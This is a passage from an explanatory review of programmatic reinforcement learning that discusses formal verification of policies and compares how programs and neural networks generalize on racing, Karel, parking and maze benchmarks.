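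A language with more familiar words makes it easier to see what to change, but the result can still be hard to predict. MicroRTS programs give units their orders in a fixed sequence, and later lines can't replace an order a unit already has, so moving a line can change the player's priorities. Bashir and colleagues describe a program that trains workers in an inner loop, which makes the player spend its resources on workers first. GPT-4's reconstruction moved this instruction to the main loop. The new version plays the same way, because at that stage of the game the player has no barracks for training soldiers and lacks the resources to build one. A reader who knew the language but not the game would expect the new version to spend its resources on other units and run out before it trained any workers.

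Abdollahi, Ameen and colleagues, including Lelis, used a computer to improve programs that people had written. Their method, POLIS, searches for a better version of one line at a time, keeping the rest fixed, until it can find no more improvements. It substantially improved programs that 27 people wrote for two games, Lunar Lander and Highway. Since POLIS works line by line, the participants might still recognize their programs afterwards. This suggests that people and search algorithms can work on the same program, but it doesn't show how well people can edit a program that a machine wrote from scratch.

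### Verification

The simplest proofs about a policy concern the program alone. For example, one can prove something about the acceleration program for TORCS by hand. Its two branches use the same formula with different targets for engine speed, 0.44 and 0.40. The formula multiplies the latest gap between target and reading by 3.97, adds 0.01 times the sum of the last five gaps, and then adds a term that is the same in both branches. For any engine readings, the two outputs therefore differ by exactly

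3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 5 × 0.04 = 0.1608

Switching branches cannot change the acceleration command by more than this amount. Verma and colleagues report that existing software could check several properties of the programs they found. However, a proof like the one above does not show that the car stays on the track, because that also depends on how the car moves.

Proving that kind of claim requires a model of the environment. If π is the policy and f is the rule that gives the next state, then

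sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ))

and a safety proof shows that no allowed starting state s₀ ever leads to a bad state. Bastani and colleagues did this for the tree that plays their toy version of Pong, which has no opponent. The difficulty is that a game can go on forever, while the software can only check a finite number of steps. They solved this by proving that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it gets back there within a fixed time. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so 40 steps are enough for it to travel down and up again. If the paddle always returns the ball in the first 40 steps, the same proof applies to the next return, and so on without end.

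The tree got a perfect score in play, but the verification software found a starting state from which it would lose. Bastani and colleagues fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer, which changed the game but not the policy.

They proved less about two other trees. One played the real Atari version of Pong. They had no equations for the motion in that game, so they could not prove that the tree would never lose. Instead they verified its robustness, meaning that small enough changes to the inputs do not change the action it chooses. The tree was given the positions of objects and did not have to work them out from the screen.

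The third tree balances a pole on a moving cart. They proved that it is stable, meaning that the system returns to its goal from any state in a certain region around that goal. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else in the region, and always decreasing as the system moves toward the goal. They had to replace the exact physics with a polynomial approximation, so the guarantee applies only to the approximation.

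Orfanos and Lelis cite this work when they mention verification as a benefit, as do Bashir and colleagues, but neither team verifies a policy of its own.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from using trees. Bastani and colleagues say that their approach scales far better than methods for verifying networks. Kohler and colleagues object that researchers use different software to verify trees and networks, so a difference in running time may partly reflect the software. Their own experiment verified only networks, using 500 random questions per task. A typical question would be whether a lunar lander close to the ground could ever fire its engine towards the ground. Larger networks took much longer to verify, which supports keeping policies small, whatever form they take. Small ReLU networks also convert exactly into oblique trees, so a proof about either version holds for both.

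Bastani and colleagues' trees contain no loops, whereas Karel programs depend on them. Loops hardly matter when verifying a program for a single 8×8 maze, because a computer could run it on every combination of the robot's position, the direction it faces and the marker's position. There are at most 64 × 4 × 64 = 16,384 of these. Proving that a program works in mazes of every size is much harder, but a general rule like "follow the right-hand wall" would be most useful with that kind of guarantee.

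In *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024) began to develop a theory of programs with loops. They designed a language for a family of grid worlds and proved that, when the goal is reachable, the language contains a program that reaches it in the fewest possible moves. They also gave an algorithm for constructing this program and a limit on its length. But the guarantee covers only the programs that their algorithm constructs, each for one particular grid world. They describe algorithms for verifying programmatic policies as "a natural next step".

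## Do programs generalize better than neural networks?

Three research teams, none of which included Lelis, reported that programs kept working on new problems where neural networks failed. In 2018 Verma and colleagues found racing programs that could finish tracks they had never driven on. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies That Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) described programs that got a car out of tighter parking spaces than any in training. In 2021 Trivedi and colleagues searched for Karel programs on small grids, and some worked just as well on 100×100 grids.

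In a 2025 paper, Rajabpour and colleagues, including Lelis, repeated all three experiments with new networks. They suspected that the original networks had lost because of how researchers trained them, so they trained the new ones with a few changes.

### Racing on unfamiliar tracks

Verma and colleagues trained their agents on one TORCS track and tested them on two others of similar difficulty, then did the same with three harder tracks. The programs finished all four unfamiliar tracks, while the networks crashed on each of them after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres.

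The networks had also lapped the training tracks faster than the programs. Rajabpour and colleagues thought this might be the real problem, because an agent that can take every bend of its training track at high speed never has to learn to slow down for a sharper one. To test the idea, they changed the reward, which at each step is

βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the car's distance from the centre line. The first term rewards progress along the track, and the other two penalize drifting sideways and being off-centre. The original experiments used β = 1, and Rajabpour and colleagues lowered it to 0.5.

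For a car moving forward, the reward equals V(β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|), so driving faster increases the reward only when the bracket is positive. If the car points straight along the track but d is 0.6, the bracket is 0.4 with β = 1 and −0.1 with β = 0.5, so at the lower β driving faster increases the penalty. Training with the lower β therefore favours a network that slows down wherever it can't keep the car near the centre.

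The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. The percentages show how many of the cautious networks that had learned the training track also finished an unfamiliar one.

| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
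| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

Most of the cautious networks were never tested, because they did not learn to complete their training track. Only 13 of 30 learned to complete G-Track-1 and only 4 of 15 learned to complete Aalborg, so the two figures of 100% are based on four networks. Rajabpour and colleagues also did not train new networks with the β = 1 reward, but took those results from the 2018 paper, which had three networks per track. Other differences between the two set-ups may therefore have helped the cautious networks.

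Still, the harder tracks are good evidence that an agent doesn't need to be a program to generalize. On Ruudskogen, all four cautious networks finished, and they were 33 seconds a lap faster than the program.

The results on the easier tracks are less clear. The program was 16 seconds a lap faster than the cautious networks on G-Track-1 and still finished both unfamiliar tracks, while about a quarter of the networks failed on one and almost a third on the other. Slow driving therefore can't fully explain the program's success there. Its steering may have helped. Verma and colleagues found that the program's steering commands varied much less than the network's on the training track, with a standard deviation of 0.13 against 0.60. They credit the sketch, which restricts the program to standard controllers.

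Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that if the search found faster programs, those would crash too, but they did not test this. They also did not repeat one of the 2018 tests, in which Verma and colleagues randomly blocked the two sensors the program relies on. On the easier training track, with a 50% chance of blocking, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing and the network drove 21.

### Karel on larger grids

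Trivedi and colleagues reported that their programs got perfect scores on 100×100 grids in two tasks, climbing a staircase and finding the way through a maze. Neither of their main neural networks scored above 0.04 on these grids. But the comparison is weak evidence about whether networks generalize.

One network took the whole grid as input. A larger grid means a larger input, so Trivedi and colleagues had to retrain this network from scratch on the 100×100 grids. Its score of 0 therefore shows that it could not learn the tasks at that size, and doesn't measure whether it could generalize from a smaller grid. The other network was an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory of earlier steps, that received only the same few observations as the programs. It scored 0.13 on the staircase even at the original size, so it had learned little that it could apply to a larger grid.

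Rajabpour and colleagues used a simpler network with no memory. They gave it the same sparse observation as the programs, plus the robot's last action. The cells around the robot can look the same whether it is going up or down the stairs, so a network given only those cells must treat the two situations alike. With the last action as an extra input, the network can distinguish them.

In each pair of scores below, the first is for the small training grid and the second for 100×100.

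| Task | LEAPS program | LSTM | Simple network with last action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

Averaged over 30 training runs, the simple network had a perfect score on four of the five tasks at both grid sizes. The LEAPS scores in the table come from Trivedi and colleagues, whose appendix already showed the programs getting much worse on TopOff and Harvester. In Harvester the robot has to pick up a marker from every cell, and no method in the table could do this on a large grid.

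Rajabpour and colleagues attribute the result to the network's sparse observations. A network given the whole grid may rely on details that happen to coincide with the right action in training. A network given only the neighbouring cells has fewer such details available, and in a maze it can learn to follow the right-hand wall. However, the LSTM had the same sparse observations, and its maze score fell from 1.00 to 0.04. Sparse observations were therefore not enough by themselves, and the simpler network seems to have mattered too.

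Tuning probably helped too. Rajabpour and colleagues varied the learning rate, network size and other settings, which allow 216 combinations, and picked the best combination by its training score. They also left out hill climbing, the strongest known program search, which had solved all five of these tasks on small grids in Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis's 2024 comparison. The only programs in the table come from LEAPS. The experiment therefore shows that a network can generalize in Karel, but it doesn't show that networks generalize better than the best programs.

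### Getting out of a tighter parking space

The parking programs are state machines. A state machine is always in one of a few modes, each with its own action, and it changes mode when a condition becomes true. The car starts between two parked cars. The program Inala and colleagues found has three modes, not counting the start and the end.

| Mode | What the car does | When the mode changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
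| 1 | Drives forward, steering left | To mode 2 when the gap in front is at most 0.31, or to mode 3 when the car is far enough out to pass the one in front |
| 2 | Reverses, steering right | To mode 1 when the gap behind is at most 0.33 |
| 3 | Drives forward, steering right | Ends when the car is parallel to the lane |

The car may get out of a large space on its first try. In a tight one, it switches between modes 1 and 2 as many times as it needs to. The program doesn't fix the number of switches, so the same few rules can handle spaces that need more manoeuvres than any in training.

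Inala and colleagues tested state machines on six control problems, including this one. The state machines worked perfectly on the harder test cases in four of the six. The neural networks mostly did well in training and badly in the tests, except on two problems, where they succeeded but took longer to reach the goal.

These results came from the best of five training runs for each method. The state machines also had an advantage, because their training used the equations for how the car moves to work out good manoeuvres, while the networks learned by trial and error.

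Rajabpour and colleagues reported every run. The distance between the parked cars was 12.0 to 13.5 in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in the test. Each policy attempted 100 training cases and 100 test cases.

| Measure | State machines (30 runs) | Networks (15 runs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success in training | 26% | 86% |
| Average success in tighter spaces | 16% | 18% |
| Runs that solved all 100 training cases | 2 | 6 |
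| Runs that solved all 100 tighter cases | 2 | 0 |

In the tighter spaces, the networks succeed slightly more often on average. The state machines look better when measured by the drop in success rate, which was 10 percentage points for them and 68 for the networks, but a policy that rarely succeeds in training can't drop far. The state machines are better if the aim is to find one policy that always works, since someone who can test 30 programs and keep the best needs only one good run.

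That last result depends on very few runs. Two of the 30 state machines were perfect, a rate of one in 15. If networks had the same rate, 15 runs would still produce no perfect network about 36% of the time, since (14/15)¹⁵ ≈ 0.36. The policies that mastered the training cases provide better evidence for the state machines. Six networks mastered them, and all six failed somewhere in the tighter spaces. Two state machines mastered them, and two, presumably the same ones, solved all the tighter cases.

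At the new rate of one in 15, the five runs behind the 2020 result would have had only about a 29% chance of producing a perfect state machine. Inala and colleagues may have been lucky, or the later runs may have differed from theirs in some way that made the search less reliable.

### A maze that needs memory

In the 2025 paper, Rajabpour and colleagues argued that the usual benchmarks undervalue the advantage of programs. They thought Parking, which was hard for both kinds of policy, suggested the kind of problem that could show this advantage. They also proposed a new benchmark, the sparse maze, which requires something networks struggle to learn.

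In an ordinary Karel maze the robot always has a wall beside it, so it can follow the wall and needs no memory. The sparse maze has corridors two cells wide, where this strategy can fail. A robot that senses only the cells around it then has to remember where it has been. Computer scientists usually handle this with a stack or a queue, both ordered lists of places still to explore. Neural networks have trouble learning to use either.

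To generate the programs, Rajabpour and colleagues used FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly writes and improves Python code. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a standard textbook algorithm. The algorithm starts a queue with the robot's cell, then repeatedly takes the cell at the front and adds that cell's unvisited open neighbours to the back. It therefore examines cells in order of how many steps they are from the robot, so the first route it finds to the goal is one of the shortest.

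The program scored 1.00 on both the 20×20 training mazes and the 100×100 test mazes. A recurrent network scored 0.09 and 0.11.

This is weak evidence that programs generalize better. The program came from a single run of FunSearch, while the network's scores are averages of 30 runs. The network also failed at the training size, so the experiment shows that it couldn't learn the task, not that it couldn't generalize. The language model had very likely seen breadth-first search many times in its training data.

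The two also had different information. The prompt for FunSearch explained how to read the positions of the goal and all the walls, and the program FunSearch wrote uses this map to plan the whole route before the robot moves. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge that breadth-first search assumes the agent can "jump around", since the next cell in the queue may be far from the last one. That is easy on a map, but a robot exploring an unknown maze would have to walk between the two cells. In the older experiments, they objected to this same kind of difference in what the agents could observe. A fairer test would give the program only the readings from neighbouring cells.

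There is some independent evidence that networks struggle with longer routes. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong et al., 2026) tested language models on shortest-path problems and found that they handled unfamiliar maps well but consistently failed on longer problems. Giving the models more computation when they answered improved their results but did not fix this failure. These models are very different from the small network in the sparse maze, but they also had trouble with larger versions of a problem they could already solve.

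### Two conditions for generalizing

The 2026 version of the paper, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, frames generalization in terms of two conditions rather than as a contest between programs and networks. Expressivity means that the set of possible policies includes one that generalizes, and discoverability means that the training or search method can find it. Inala and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2020, when they argued that state machines were both "realizable" and "identifiable".

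In the Harvester task, the Karel language can express what looks like a general solution, but LEAPS did not find it. Trivedi and colleagues wrote this solution by hand. Its loops run for as long as there are markers to pick up, so nothing in it depends on the size of the grid. Trivedi and colleagues point out that the program is longer and more complex than most of the random programs they used to train LEAPS.

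A high training score doesn't guarantee that the search has found a general solution either. Trivedi and colleagues asked volunteers to improve a LEAPS program for FourCorner, and one edited version got a perfect score by moving nine cells between corners. On a 100×100 grid, it would stop far short of the next corner. The researchers' handwritten solution moves until the way ahead is blocked, which works on a grid of any size. Both programs can be written in the language and both solve the training task, so the reward doesn't favor the general one.

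Restricting the network can provide that reason. A network whose only inputs are its surroundings and its last action cannot count nine moves, so it has to use the wall. In this case the network's limits help it more than the program's ability to count would.

According to the 2026 paper, the programs and networks in the three older benchmarks generalize about equally well because the languages allow much the same policies as the networks. This is true even of Karel, whose language has loops, because a network chooses a new action at every step and can therefore repeat a behaviour without having a loop inside it. Parking doesn't need an explicit loop either. Rajabpour and colleagues note that a plain decision tree could produce the back-and-forth movement if it knew the car's last action, but they could not find a network that learned to do this reliably. On Parking, then, the networks seem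 to meet the first condition but not the second.

A method that can express a general policy and can find it will generalize almost by definition, so the two conditions don't predict which method will succeed on a new problem. They are more useful for diagnosing failures, because a policy the language cannot express requires a different language, while one the search cannot find requires a different search, reward or set of observations.

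The 2025 title, *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, presupposes that programs have an advantage that the benchmarks hide. On the project page for that version, Rajabpour and colleagues recommend programs for problems that need stacks, queues and other structures that networks have difficulty learning. The abstract of the 2026 version omits this recommendation, and in its lay summary they advise researchers to check the two conditions instead of asking whether programs or networks generalize better. They still propose the sparse maze as a benchmark on the 2026 project page, so they have not given up the idea that some problems favour programs.

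The 2026 abstract is also more favourable to networks than the 2025 paper, which concluded that programs generalized slightly better on Parking. According to the abstract, networks can "match or exceed" programs on all three older benchmarks. For Parking, the 2025 figures support that claim only when performance is measured by average success.
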